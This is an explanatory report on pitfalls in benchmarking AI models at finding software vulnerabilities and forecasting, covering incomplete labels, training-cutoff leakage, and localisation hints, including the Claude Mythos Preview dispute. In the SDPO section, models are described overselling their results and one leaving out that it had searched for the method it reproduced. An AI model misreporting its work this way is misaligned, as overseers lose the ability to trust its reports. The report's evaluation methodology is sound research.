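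*An Empirical Study on the Performance of Vulnerability Prediction Models*, by Sellitto, Sheykina and colleagues, reports that with realistic labels the mean Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.08 for Linux, 0.22 for OpenSSL and 0.10 for Wireshark. A perfect predictor scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. Falessi and colleagues class anything below 0.2 as low. Predictors that had looked promising with perfect labels were therefore close to guessing on Linux and Wireshark.

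Sellitto and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two web applications, phpMyAdmin and Moodle, with 126 vulnerabilities between them. They tested a predictor by cross-validation and then in order of release, first with perfect labels and then with only the labels known at the time. It too did considerably worse outside the artificial setting of cross-validation.

Past vulnerabilities may still be useful for prediction despite the low scores. In realistic training data, every file without a reported vulnerability counts as clean, including files with vulnerabilities that nobody has found. In *Learning from What We Know*, Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2020) avoided most of these doubtful labels by training only on files that developers had repaired. They trained a translation program to turn vulnerable code into its repaired version and to leave other functions from the same files unchanged.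 If the program alters a new piece of code, the method treats that code as probably vulnerable. With realistic labels on the same three projects, the method reached a mean MCC of 0.39, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.58. Garg and colleagues also changed the prediction method, so the better labels may explain only part of the gain.

Researchers disagree about which labels belong in the test set. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* criticizes Jimenez and colleagues for restricting the training labels but testing against the complete record, including vulnerabilities that nobody knew about at the time. It instead tests against the labels available by the next observation date, a year later, because a developer would have had those.

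Labels from the following year show how useful the tool would have seemed to a team at the time, but they count a correct warning as false if nobody had confirmed it by then. The complete record is better for judging whether the tool was right. Testing against that record gives the tool no unfair advantage, as long as nobody uses the test results to train or adjust the tool.

*Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* also rebuilt four vulnerability datasets year by year and used them to train and test five neural models. If the models were learning, they should have improved as the data grew and the labels became more reliable, but they showed no consistent improvement. In an earlier experiment on the DiverseVul dataset, the F-score had risen from 0.38 to 0.46 as the training share went from 10% to 90%. But that experiment drew its samples at random from the finished record, so even the smallest sample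 could contain labels from later years. The paper concludes that most of the models were not learning. However, its test labels were also incomplete, and differences between years in what people had discovered could have hidden some improvement.

### Reported bugs that match no record

The consequences for AI benchmarks are inferred from research on defect prediction and have not been measured. The most immediate one concerns bugs that a model reports but the benchmark does not list.

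Suppose an agent examines an old version of a program that has ten documented bugs. It submits 20 distinct reports, eight of which match documented bugs. The other 12 may be false alarms or real bugs that nobody had recorded, including some that the maintainers may have fixed without announcing them or requesting a CVE. If the evaluator counts all 12 as false, the measured precision is 40%, but if three of them are real, the true precision is 55%. The accuracy of the measured false-alarm rate therefore depends on how well the evaluator checks the unmatched reports.

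Bugs disclosed after a model's training cutoff protect best against memorised answers, but they are likely to have the least complete records. They usually come from recent versions of a program, and people have had little time to find the other bugs in those versions. Song and Minku also found that defects tended to take longer to surface as a project grew older, so the record for new code may fill up more slowly than it did for old code. Waiting a few years would improve the record, but by then newer models will have trained on the answers.

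Missing records can also distort the ranking of AI models. Automatic matching penalises reports that match no recorded bug, so a model that finds bugs nobody had noticed can rank below one that finds only familiar kinds, even though it is better suited to searching for undiscovered bugs. Song and Minku's reassuring result on rankings is weak evidence here, because they compared four versions of one algorithm, and language models from different developers probably differ more than that.

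### Samples made only of discoveries

Documented bugs are not a random sample of all bugs, because earlier methods found each of them. A model's score on documented bugs can therefore mislead even if every label is correct. In an invented example, a program has 50 shallow bugs and 50 deep ones, and earlier methods have found most of the shallow bugs but few of the deep ones. A model finds 60% of the shallow bugs and 10% of the deep ones, whether or not they are documented. It therefore finds 35% of all the bugs but a larger share of the documented ones.

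| | Documented bugs | Undiscovered bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 40 | 10 |
| Deep | 10 | 40 |
| Found by the model | 25 of 50 (50%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark of known bugs but would find only 20% of the bugs that remain undiscovered. If no answers have leaked, removing memorised cases would not correct this overestimate. A benchmark can also underestimate a model that is good at finding bugs earlier methods missed.

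The source of a benchmark's bugs gives some idea of how its scores are biased. All of CyberGym's vulnerabilities come from a service that looks for crashes, so a high score is little evidence that a system can find flaws that cause no crash, such as a missing permission check that lets a stranger read private files. One AI analyser found all the cases in *HoF-Bench*, so they probably favour systems with similar strengths.

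Using only recent code also biases a benchmark towards bugs that people find quickly. If an evaluator at the end of 2026 collects documented bugs that developers introduced in 2025, every bug in the set was found within two years. Choosing bugs by disclosure date is better because it also includes older bugs. An evaluator can also report how long each bug went undiscovered and give separate scores for bugs found early and late.

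Forecasting benchmarks have a similar problem when they keep only resolved questions. Suppose 100 questions are asked on 1 January 2025, each about whether a different event will happen before 1 January 2030. Each year, every event that has not yet happened has a 10% chance of happening. About 41 of the events will happen by the deadline, so a well-informed forecaster gives each a probability of 41%. After one year, about ten questions have resolved "yes" and none has resolved "no", because the deadline is still four years away.

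An evaluator who tests models on the ten resolved questions will reward the wrong forecaster. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), averaged over the questions. A lower score is better.

| Forecast for every question | Brier score, ten resolved after a year | Brier score, all 100 after the deadline |
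|---|---|---|
| 41% | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.53 |

The careless forecast of 95% looks almost perfect after a year but eventually scores worse than a 50% forecast, which would get a Brier score of 0.25. Questions about whether something will last until a distant date have the opposite bias, because they can resolve early only as "no".

An evaluator can avoid this by including every question whose deadline has passed and leaving out the others, even if their answers are already known. In the example, none of the 100 questions would qualify before 2030. A backtest built this way from recent questions can therefore cover only short-range forecasts, and a good score is weak evidence of skill at predicting events several years ahead.

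## Dating each case against the training cutoff

To find cases that a model can't have memorised, an evaluator needs two dates for each pairing of case and model. The first public trace is the earliest day on which anything revealing the answer was public. The other date is the latest day from which the developer could have taken training data. If the first public trace is later, the case is clean for that model. Both dates take some work to establish, because a single bug has half a dozen dates and developers' published cutoffs are only approximate.

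### The dates of a bug

Most documented bugs leave a series of records, usually in something like this order:

| Record | What a reader could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Commit that introduces the fault | The faulty code, with nothing to mark it as faulty |
| Public bug or crash report, if there is one | That a fault exists, and often roughly where |
| Fix in the public code | The lines at fault and usually what was wrong with them |
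| Release containing the fix | The same, in a more widely copied form |
| Advisory | What an attacker could do, and in which versions |
| CVE record | A short summary under a standard identifier |
| Write-ups | A full explanation, sometimes with a working attack |

Evaluators often date a bug by its advisory or CVE record because databases list those dates uniformly. The date of the fix is a better choice when it is earlier, since the code change alone can reveal the answer. Maintainers often fix a vulnerability quietly and announce it after users have had time to install the new version. For a set of Firefox patches that Anthropic studied, the median gap between patch and release was 19 days, which the company calls fast by industry standards.

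Attackers can work from the patch alone. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3 worked backwards from patches that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A patch that appeared once in a model's training data, among billions of other texts, will help the model less than one it can read during the test. But the patch still contains the answer, and the evaluator can't tell how much of it the model retained.

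The relevant date for a code change is the day it reached the public repository. The commit timestamp can mislead, because it records when a developer made the change, and the developer may have kept it in a private copy of the code for weeks. If a dozen programs include the same image library and one of them repaired the flaw in its own copy a year earlier, that repair is the first public trace. A bug report also counts if it would help a competent reader narrow the search. The year in a CVE identifier is a poor guide, since an organisation can reserve a number well before publishing anything under it. When the evidence leaves a range of dates, the evaluator should take the earliest.

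### The dates of an event

Forecasting questions have a similar series of dates. Suppose a question asks whether a minister will leave office before July. The first public trace of the answer is a newspaper report on 3 March that she is going to resign. She leaves on 20 March, and the forecasting site marks the question as resolved on 2 April. A model with training data up to 15 March would pass a check that compares its cutoff with the outcome or resolution date, although it could have learned the answer from the newspaper.

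If a question asks whether a minister will leave office by a deadline and the minister stays, the answer won't appear in a news report. A "no" becomes certain only when the deadline passes, or earlier if something makes the departure impossible.

Forecasts also need a stricter rule than bugs. A model whose data end in August 2024 can't have read who won that November's US presidential election. But if an evaluator asks it for a forecast as of 1 March 2024, it already knows that Joe Biden withdrew in July, which no forecaster knew in March. The training data must therefore end by the as-of date, and the as-of date must come before the first public trace:

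end of training data ≤ as-of date < first public trace.

For a bug, the as-of date is the last day before the first public trace, so the two conditions amount to one.

### How late the training data run

Developers usually publish a training cutoff as a single month, but sometimes they give two. Anthropic gives a "reliable" cutoff, up to which the model's knowledge is supposed to be good, and an overall cutoff. The later date is the relevant one for leakage, because training data with little material from a period can still include the relevant commit.

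Some training data may be newer than even the later date, because developers train a model in stages and the later stages may use newer text than the first. Pre-training on a huge collection of text takes months and supplies most of the model's knowledge. A further stage uses smaller amounts of carefully chosen material, and post-training then turns the model into an assistant that can reason and use tools. A developer that trains coding agents on exercises from real repositories, for example, could easily include a bug that someone repaired after the stated cutoff.

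Outsiders can estimate where a model's knowledge ends by testing it. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) quizzed each model on dated events from Wikipedia, with eight possible answers per question. Errors rose gradually instead of jumping at one date, which Shankar explains by saying that recent events are under-represented in the training data and that models can correctly guess some events from shortly after the data end. He therefore used the midpoint of the rise as his estimate. The estimate for GPT-5.4 agreed with OpenAI's published cutoff, and the estimate for the GPT-5.6 family was around late February 2026.

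Claude Opus 5 was an exception. Its published cutoff is May 2026, but it seemed to do no better on the news quiz than earlier models with a January cutoff, and Shankar got the same result when he asked about versions of software packages. The developer may have added a small amount of newer text late in training, too little to show up in a quiz about the news. If so, the quiz date would be the wrong one to use. Although a quiz can show that a model has learned about a period, a failed quiz does not rule out that the training data contained text from that period. Shankar calls all his figures estimates.

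Asking the model for its cutoff is even less reliable. The maintainers of Alibaba's Qwen models have warned that such answers are untrustworthy because the models are not trained to identify themselves. Recent OpenAI models also receive the current date with every API request, which could affect their answers.

The model behind a name can change as well. OpenAI notes in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that it keeps revising its models, and that its comparison scores come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from scores it published earlier. An evaluator should record the exact version and the test date, because a cutoff published at launch may not apply to a later revision.

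### Choosing a buffer

The safest bound on a model's training data is the release date of the exact version tested, because the data can't include text written after that date. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, used this bound for a set of 22 attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. All the attacks took place after mid-February 2026, and each had to come after the release of every model tested.

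The drawback of the release rule is the number of cases it excludes. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 has a cutoff of May 2025. Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026, so the rule discards about eight months of cases that are later than the stated cutoff. For GPT-5.2, which has a cutoff of August 2025 and was released on 11 December, the rule discards a little over three months of cases.

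A sensible compromise is to sort the cases into three groups. Let T be the earliest plausible date of a case's first public trace, C the last day of the stated cutoff month, and R the model's release date.

- If T ≤ C, the model may have seen the answer, and the case is exposed.
- If C < T ≤ R, the case is uncertain.
- If T > R, the case is clean.

For a forecasting question, the as-of date replaces T in the last two lines. The main score should come from the clean group. If that group is too small, the evaluator can replace R with C plus a fixed buffer, such as three months, and accept some risk. Developers publish too little about their later training stages to justify any particular buffer length, so the evaluator should choose one before seeing the scores and check whether a longer buffer would change the result.

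### One bug and two models

The choice of date can move a case by years, as a hypothetical bug shows. In May 2019, a developer of an image library forgets to check the length of a header field. Nobody notices until 3 February 2026, when a researcher reports the flaw privately. On 20 February, the maintainer adds the missing check to the public code with the commit message "tidy up header parsing". The advisory follows on 2 June, the CVE record on 5 June and the researcher's account on 30 June.

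Model A has a cutoff of 31 December 2025 and was released on 10 March 2026. Model B has a cutoff of 31 March 2026 and was released on 15 July 2026.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Date the bug by its advisory, compare with the cutoff | Clean | Clean, by 63 days |
| Date the bug by its fix, compare with the cutoff | Clean, by 51 days | Exposed |
| Date the bug by its fix, compare cutoff and release | Uncertain | Exposed |

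An evaluator who dated the bug by the advisory would count it as clean for both models, although the fix had been public for more than five weeks when Model B's training data ended. Model A probably never saw the fix, because its developer would have had to add a new, uninformative commit to the training data in the last 18 days before release. But the evaluator can't check this, so the bug belongs in the uncertain group. It would count as clean under a 30-day buffer but not a 60-day one.

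A comparison between the two models should use only cases that are clean for both, which in practice means cases newer than the later model's bound.

### Old code with a newly found fault

The faulty line in this example was public for almost seven years before anyone fixed it, so both models will have trained on it, perhaps many times in copies of the library. Training on the faulty line does not by itself invalidate the case for a model whose data end before the fix.

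Familiarity with the code may still help. A model that has trained on the library's code, documentation and old bug reports may know which functions handle untrusted files and what mistakes the maintainers tend to make. It may also have seen a fix for a similar length check elsewhere in the same file. If the fault is a common one, that earlier fix is almost a hint, and the evaluator should note it next to the case. Familiarity could also hurt, because a model that has seen the same code hundreds of times with no mention of a fault may assume it is correct. Evaluators can't tell from the date alone which effect is larger; tests on closed-source code, which the model has not seen, are better suited to that.

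### EVMbench and its critics

EVMbench's makers did not select its cases by date. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released the benchmark in February 2026, with help from the security company OtterSec, to test whether agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts. Most of the flaws come from Code4rena, a site where auditors compete to find vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes them as "historical and publicly documented". In the original evaluation, the best agent found 45.6% of the flaws.

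Twelve days after the launch, OpenZeppelin objected that the cases came mainly from public audits of 2024 and 2025, while the best models had cutoffs between May and August 2025. Peng and colleagues later reported that about 36 of the 40 code repositories came from contests that had ended before August 2025. The benchmark's makers had switched off web access during the test and put a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers filter out a document, into some of its files. Neither measure affects audit reports that earlier models had already been trained on.

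OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest in the matter, since it sells human audits and ends its article by announcing its own AI security work. But the dates are easy to verify, and it fairly concedes that exposure does not necessarily let a model identify the flaw immediately. Peng and colleagues' results support this, as only one of their 26 agent configurations found a flaw in Coinbase's wallet software that a March 2024 audit had reported.

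OpenAI's announcement lists several limitations of the benchmark but does not include exposure in training. It gives the number of vulnerabilities as 117, while both critics count 120, and does not explain the difference.

A few of the cases were probably free of leakage. Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* mentions tasks from unreleased contracts, and OpenAI mentions scenarios from the security review of Tempo, a new payments blockchain. When OpenZeppelin looked for errors, it concentrated on audits later than August 2025, where memorisation was least likely. It rejected four flaws that the benchmark rated as high severity, all in Tempo's contracts. One supposedly let an attacker drain deposits by making a subtraction go below zero and wrap around. In the contract's version of the programming language, such a subtraction cancels the transaction. If OpenZeppelin is right, some of the cases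 with the least risk of leakage had wrong answers, perhaps because few outsiders had been able to check them.

On the 22 newer attacks, Claude Opus 4.6 again had the best detection score, rising from 47.5% on EVMbench to 65.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools fell from 37.5% to 30.0%. No agent managed a profitable attack in any of 110 attempts, although the best score on EVMbench's exploitation tasks was 61.1%. These differences do not measure memorisation, because the tasks changed along with the dates. Each new case had a single flaw to find, while many of EVMbench's audits had several. The new exploitation tasks were also stricter, since agents had to work on a copy of the real blockchain and end with a net profit.

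### Two benchmarks built on newer cases

N-Day-Bench, from Winfunc Research, uses only n-days (vulnerabilities that are already public) disclosed after the models' training cutoffs. Each month it scans 1,000 advisories in GitHub's database and builds a new set of cases from those that meet its quality criteria. The April 2026 set had 47 cases. GPT-5.4 came first with about 84 points, and GLM-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 followed within seven points. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 68.5. With so few cases, the gaps between the top four are too small to support a ranking.

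The monthly refresh solves most of the problem that EVMbench has. But disclosure can come after the fix, so the benchmark could still include a bug like the invented one above. The projects' public histories would usually show which cases this affects.

*I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), a much smaller benchmark, asked five models to repair 20 recent CVEs in Python projects. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in half of its 60 runs. Sixteen of the CVEs became public after March 2026. The article describes all 20 as later than the models' cutoffs but acknowledges that a fix may precede its CVE by months or even years. It argues that a model is unlikely to have trained on the advisory, the vulnerable code and the fix together.

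That is reassuring for a test of finding bugs, where a lone commit with a vague message helps little, but less so for a test of repairing them, because the commit contains the fix. The article also says, correctly, that exposure can't be verified without access to the training data. But the database it used links each CVE to the commit that fixed it, and the dates of those commits would have shown which cases were in doubt.

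### How a clean case expires

A case that is absent from the training data of today's models will appear in that of later ones, sometimes within months. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, encountered this problem while testing whether AI can invent new training methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a task built around Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, earlier methods of this kind learn only from a single reward for each attempt, while SDPO also uses written feedback, such as error messages, that explains why an attempt failed.

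Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and 3,000 GPU-hours each, with no internet access, and asked them to invent something better. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, according to Owen and Bye. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, or 15% when adjusted for its slower training, and seemed to copy older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models oversold their results in their write-ups.

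Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had come out by the time the researchers finished their report in October 2026. The models' training data probably included the paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memorisation. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

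The task had become a test of carrying out a known idea, so the scores are not evidence that Astra was more inventive than Sol. The test still had some value, because neither newer model matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text of the paper.

The SDPO paper appeared in January 2026, about a month before the knowledge cutoff that Shankar estimates for the GPT-5.6 family, so dates alone cannot rule out that Sol had seen it. Under the three-group rule, the case would be uncertain at best. Sol's poor result and its reliance on older methods are consistent with Owen and Bye's judgement that it had no knowledge of the paper, but they are weaker evidence than a publication date after the model's release would have been.

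Whether a case is clean depends on both the case and the model, so an evaluator has to check again for every new release. New cases are clean for all the older models too. An evaluator who adds new bugs to a benchmark every month can therefore compare last year's models with the newest one on the same clean set, as long as the developers keep the old versions available.

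## What the task itself gives away

A case can pass every date check and still leak its answer, because the evaluator knew the answer when writing the task. When evaluators already know where a bug is, they choose which code to show the model and how to describe the fault. They also choose whether to ask about an election, and how to word the question, after learning the result. These choices can give the model information that someone searching for an unknown bug or forecasting an open question would not have.

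### Hints about where a bug is

A localisation hint is information in the task about where the known bug is in the code. In 2026 the developers of FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, fixed a 17-year-old flaw in the part of the kernel that checks the credentials of network requests. To show how much localisation hints help, the table lists those an evaluator could give about this bug, from none to the strongest. The counts for the kernel and the file come from Stanislav Fort's *System Over Model*, a report by the security company AISLE.

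| What the task gives the model | Code to search | Work left for the model |
|---|---|---|
| The whole kernel | About 7.5 million lines in 35,000 files | Decide where to look and what to look for, then recognise the fault |
| The file | 1,653 lines | Find the faulty function and the fault in it |
| The function | A few dozen lines | Notice the fault |
| The function and the type of bug | The same | Find where a bug of that type occurs |
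| The function and a description of the mechanism | The same | Check that the description is right |

Naming the file removes more than 99.9% of the code, and naming the function removes most of what remains.

An evaluator can reveal a bug's location before its type, or its type before its location. In the web tasks of *AgentCyberRange* (2026), the agent gets only the target's address at the hardest level. The next level adds which pages are vulnerable, and the easiest adds the type of each vulnerability. In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave the type first. Their agents received a complete repository and the standard description of a class of weakness, and had to name the files that the later security fix changed. On the benchmark's 500 tasks, the best of 27 language models reached an F1 score of 0.229, and no model named a correct file on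 38.4% of the tasks. Each agent could run only 15 terminal commands, so longer searches might have done better. Even so, finding the right file was clearly a large part of the work, and a model can skip that part when the task supplies the file.

*BountyBench* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much each kind of hint reduces an agent's work. Across 40 vulnerabilities, one agent produced 2.43 million tokens (word fragments) of output with no information, 2.35 million when it knew the class of weakness, and 2.28 million when it also had the title of the original report. With the full report, it produced 0.84 million, about two thirds less than with no information. The effect varied a lot between tasks, and on a few the agent wrote more with the full report than with no information.

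The standard CyberGym task gives the agent a strong hint, the developer's message about the fix as rewritten by GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues discarded cases in which the message was too vague about details such as the bug's approximate location and root cause. The task is probably easier than working from an ordinary bug report, because the developer who wrote the message had already found the cause, whereas users who report a bug often know only the symptom. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) nevertheless calls this the most realistic of CyberGym's four levels, because it resembles the position of a developer with a bug report.

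Even when a task doesn't include the bug's location, it usually reveals that there is a bug to find. An auditor reading new code doesn't know whether it contains one. Priyanshu and colleagues removed this hint by also giving each agent the repaired repository, with the same instructions. The right answer for the repaired code was to report nothing, but some systems that were good at finding vulnerable files reported files there too.

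### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Localisation hints were at the centre of a public dispute in April 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, because it considered the model unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described some of the bugs the model had found, including the FreeBSD flaw and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system. The researchers had turned to unknown bugs partly because a model may remember the solution to a known one. But more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched, so they could describe only a few. Outsiders who wanted to know whether other models could do the same had to test them on those few, which by then were known bugs.

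Anthropic's agents also worked file by file, but no one used hindsight to choose the files. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and the agents then worked down the list. Each agent could run the program to test its suspicions, and another agent checked the reports at the end.

The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, the average cost was about $500, though the old bug was the most serious. A test that starts from the right file measures something like the $50 run and leaves out the other runs that someone looking for unknown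 bugs would have to pay for.

#### AISLE's test

AISLE replied within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the faulty function from the FreeBSD kernel and gave it to eight models, most of them small or cheap. He told them what the function did and which of its values came from the network, then asked for a security assessment. All eight found the flaw. The smallest had 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

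The OpenBSD bug was harder, even though the prompt included an instruction to consider what happens when a number passes its maximum and starts again from the bottom, which nearly describes the mechanism. Only GPT-OSS-120b gave the whole explanation. Kimi K2 gave part of it, and Qwen3 32B labeled the code secure.

Fort stated these conditions and called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. But others could easily omit the conditions when repeating the results. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie wrote that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper models, but did not mention that AISLE had isolated the code first.

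A reader named Chase Brower then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE called this a fair test and ran both versions through its models. Six of them completed three runs on each version.

| Model | Reported a flaw in the faulty version | Reported a flaw in the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
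| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The last three models reported a flaw every time, whether or not there was one. They had explained the real flaw largely correctly, so they had not merely guessed. But a user who didn't already know the answer could not have told their true reports from their false ones. Fort conceded that the prompt had probably encouraged the models to look for problems.

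#### Semgrep's test

On 17 April 2026, the code-scanning company Semgrep published *Needles and haystacks*, an experiment that varied the size of the hint. Semgrep reports eight runs for each of five models, first with the whole file and then with only the faulty function. The table shows the results for the FreeBSD bug. A model counted as naming the mechanism if it gave the right function as its main finding and explained how the flaw arose.

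| Model | Whole file: mentioned the right function | Whole file: named the mechanism | Function only: named the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The score for Opus 4.6 rose from zero to eight although the model and the bug stayed the same. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the rise because, according to AISLE, FreeBSD issued its advisory on 26 March 2026, seven weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The higher score came from the evaluator's choice of which lines to show the model.

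The size of the effect depends heavily on the marking scheme. In seven of its eight whole-file runs, Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function, but only after reporting a different bug. An evaluator who accepted any mention of the function would have found a difference of seven against eight. But that rule would be useless for the other half of the experiment, because a model that sees only one function can hardly name the wrong one. Gemini pointed to the right function in all eight of its single-function runs and never explained the mechanism.

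On the OpenBSD bug, only one of the 40 whole-file runs gave the right function as its main finding. When given only the function, Opus 4.6 identified at least two of the three parts of the explanation in every run, and GPT-5.4 did so in six runs. Gemini still missed the bug in all eight of its runs.

Semgrep concluded that none of the models could find either bug without "extremely revealing hints". This is slightly too strong, because Semgrep's own table shows that GPT-5.4 succeeded in two whole-file runs on the FreeBSD bug. Eight runs is also a small sample. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would fail all eight about once in 17 experiments, and Anthropic had made a thousand runs on OpenBSD. But Semgrep's whole-file test was much easier than a real search, because the company had picked the file knowing it contained the bug.

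David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, also gave models the right file, using six bugs that Anthropic had attributed to Mythos or probably found with it. Three models tried each bug three times, and only six of the 54 attempts identified the intended flaw. Five of the six were by GPT-5.5. The other was by a model the paper calls Claude Opus 4.7, but the methods section gives the identifier for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so this score may belong to a much older model. Four of the six successes were on the FreeBSD bug, and no model found the OpenBSD one. The FreeBSD bug, which made AISLE's result famous, was thus the easiest of the set, and even Fort describes it as straightforward.

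#### Whether the system matters more than the model

AISLE claimed more broadly that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". Fort argues that cheap models can recognise many flaws once they are shown the right code. A surrounding program can show them every piece of code in turn, and further checks can remove the false alarms. If that works, an expensive model is not essential. The results on repaired code cast doubt on those checks, because a system that has to discard thousands of plausible false reports may discard true ones as well.

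A week after Anthropic's announcement, Fort tested the argument with a simple scanner. For each file, one model call writes a short security briefing and another looks for bugs. Several further rounds then try to reject the findings. Six models received the complete FreeBSD file three times each. They detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired file. GPT-OSS-20b, which had raised a false alarm every time in the earlier test, raised none. This is good evidence that the surrounding system can make up for some of a model's weaknesses.

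The file was still chosen with hindsight. Fort replies that the scanner treats every file separately, so it would have reached the right one anyway and analysed it in the same way. That is true of the chance of detecting the bug, but scanning more files also produces more false alarms. When AISLE scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. The company then used coding assistants to help review the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings. Several were real and previously unknown, including a memory bug about 26 years old. These are AISLE's strongest evidence, because nobody knew the answers beforehand.

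The known bugs in the same report are weaker evidence because of how AISLE selected them. The company had discovered 15 vulnerabilities in the encryption library OpenSSL and chose for the test the one the scanner detected most reliably. Fort says the simple scanner would probably miss many of the others. He had also tuned the prompts to memory errors in C and C++, and the FreeBSD bug is one of these, so the models had a general hint about its type.

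clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent rerun of AISLE's scanner, shows how much the false alarms matter. The author tried two open models. Both found the bug when they scanned its file alone, but both seemed to miss it in a scan of about 50 files from the same part of the kernel. Repetition showed that the misses were largely bad luck. Gemma 4 31B found the bug in all 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14 repeats of the checking stage. This supports Fort's point that detection does not depend on having only one file to scan.

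However, Gemma's first scan of the 50 files had produced 30 supposed vulnerabilities. The author read them all and found one real defect, which was not the known bug. The author then added a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, which cut the 30 findings to five. That result may overstate how well the stage works, because the author designed it after reading those findings, but it also cut the other model's 21 findings to four.

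Every party had a commercial interest in its conclusions. Anthropic benefits if finding serious bugs seems to require its most advanced model. AISLE sells a scanner that can use models from various developers, and The Next Web's *Avast’s former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day* reports that the company claims ten times the cost efficiency of Mythos. The clearbluejar author teaches a course on building such systems. Semgrep concluded that language models work best when a conventional program first selects the code for them to examine, and admitted that this finding was "not unwelcome". In the experiment, however, Semgrep's researchers selected the function themselves because they knew where the bug was, so the results do not show that a program would have selected it.

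None of the outside tests included Mythos, so they could not show how much better it would have done with the same hints and budget. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found a clear advance in exploiting vulnerabilities, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with the same funding.

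### Questions that reveal their own answers

A model that knows every file in a test contains a bug can answer "vulnerable" without reading the code. Forecasting tests have a similar weakness, which Paleka and colleagues call logical leakage. Their question about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday could be scored in 2025 only if the answer was "no". Other questions reveal a "yes" in the same way.

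Suppose that in December 2026 someone builds a test from questions that forecasters discussed in January 2024, and keeps only those whose answers are known by then. The questions below are invented.

| Question from January 2024 | Could a "yes" be certain by December 2026? | Could a "no" be certain by then? | What a model can deduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the country leave the trade bloc before July 2026? | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
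| Will the country leave the trade bloc before 2035? | Yes | No | It left |
| Will the ruling party stay in power until 2035? | No | Yes | It lost power |

Telling the model that today is 1 January 2024 may not prevent these deductions, because it may recognise that it is taking a backtest.

To fix this, Paleka and colleagues propose keeping a question only if the evaluator could verify every possible answer at the time of the test. In practice, this means using only questions whose deadline has passed. This rule keeps the question about leaving before July 2026 and drops the two with a 2035 deadline, even if the country has already left the bloc and the party has already lost power.

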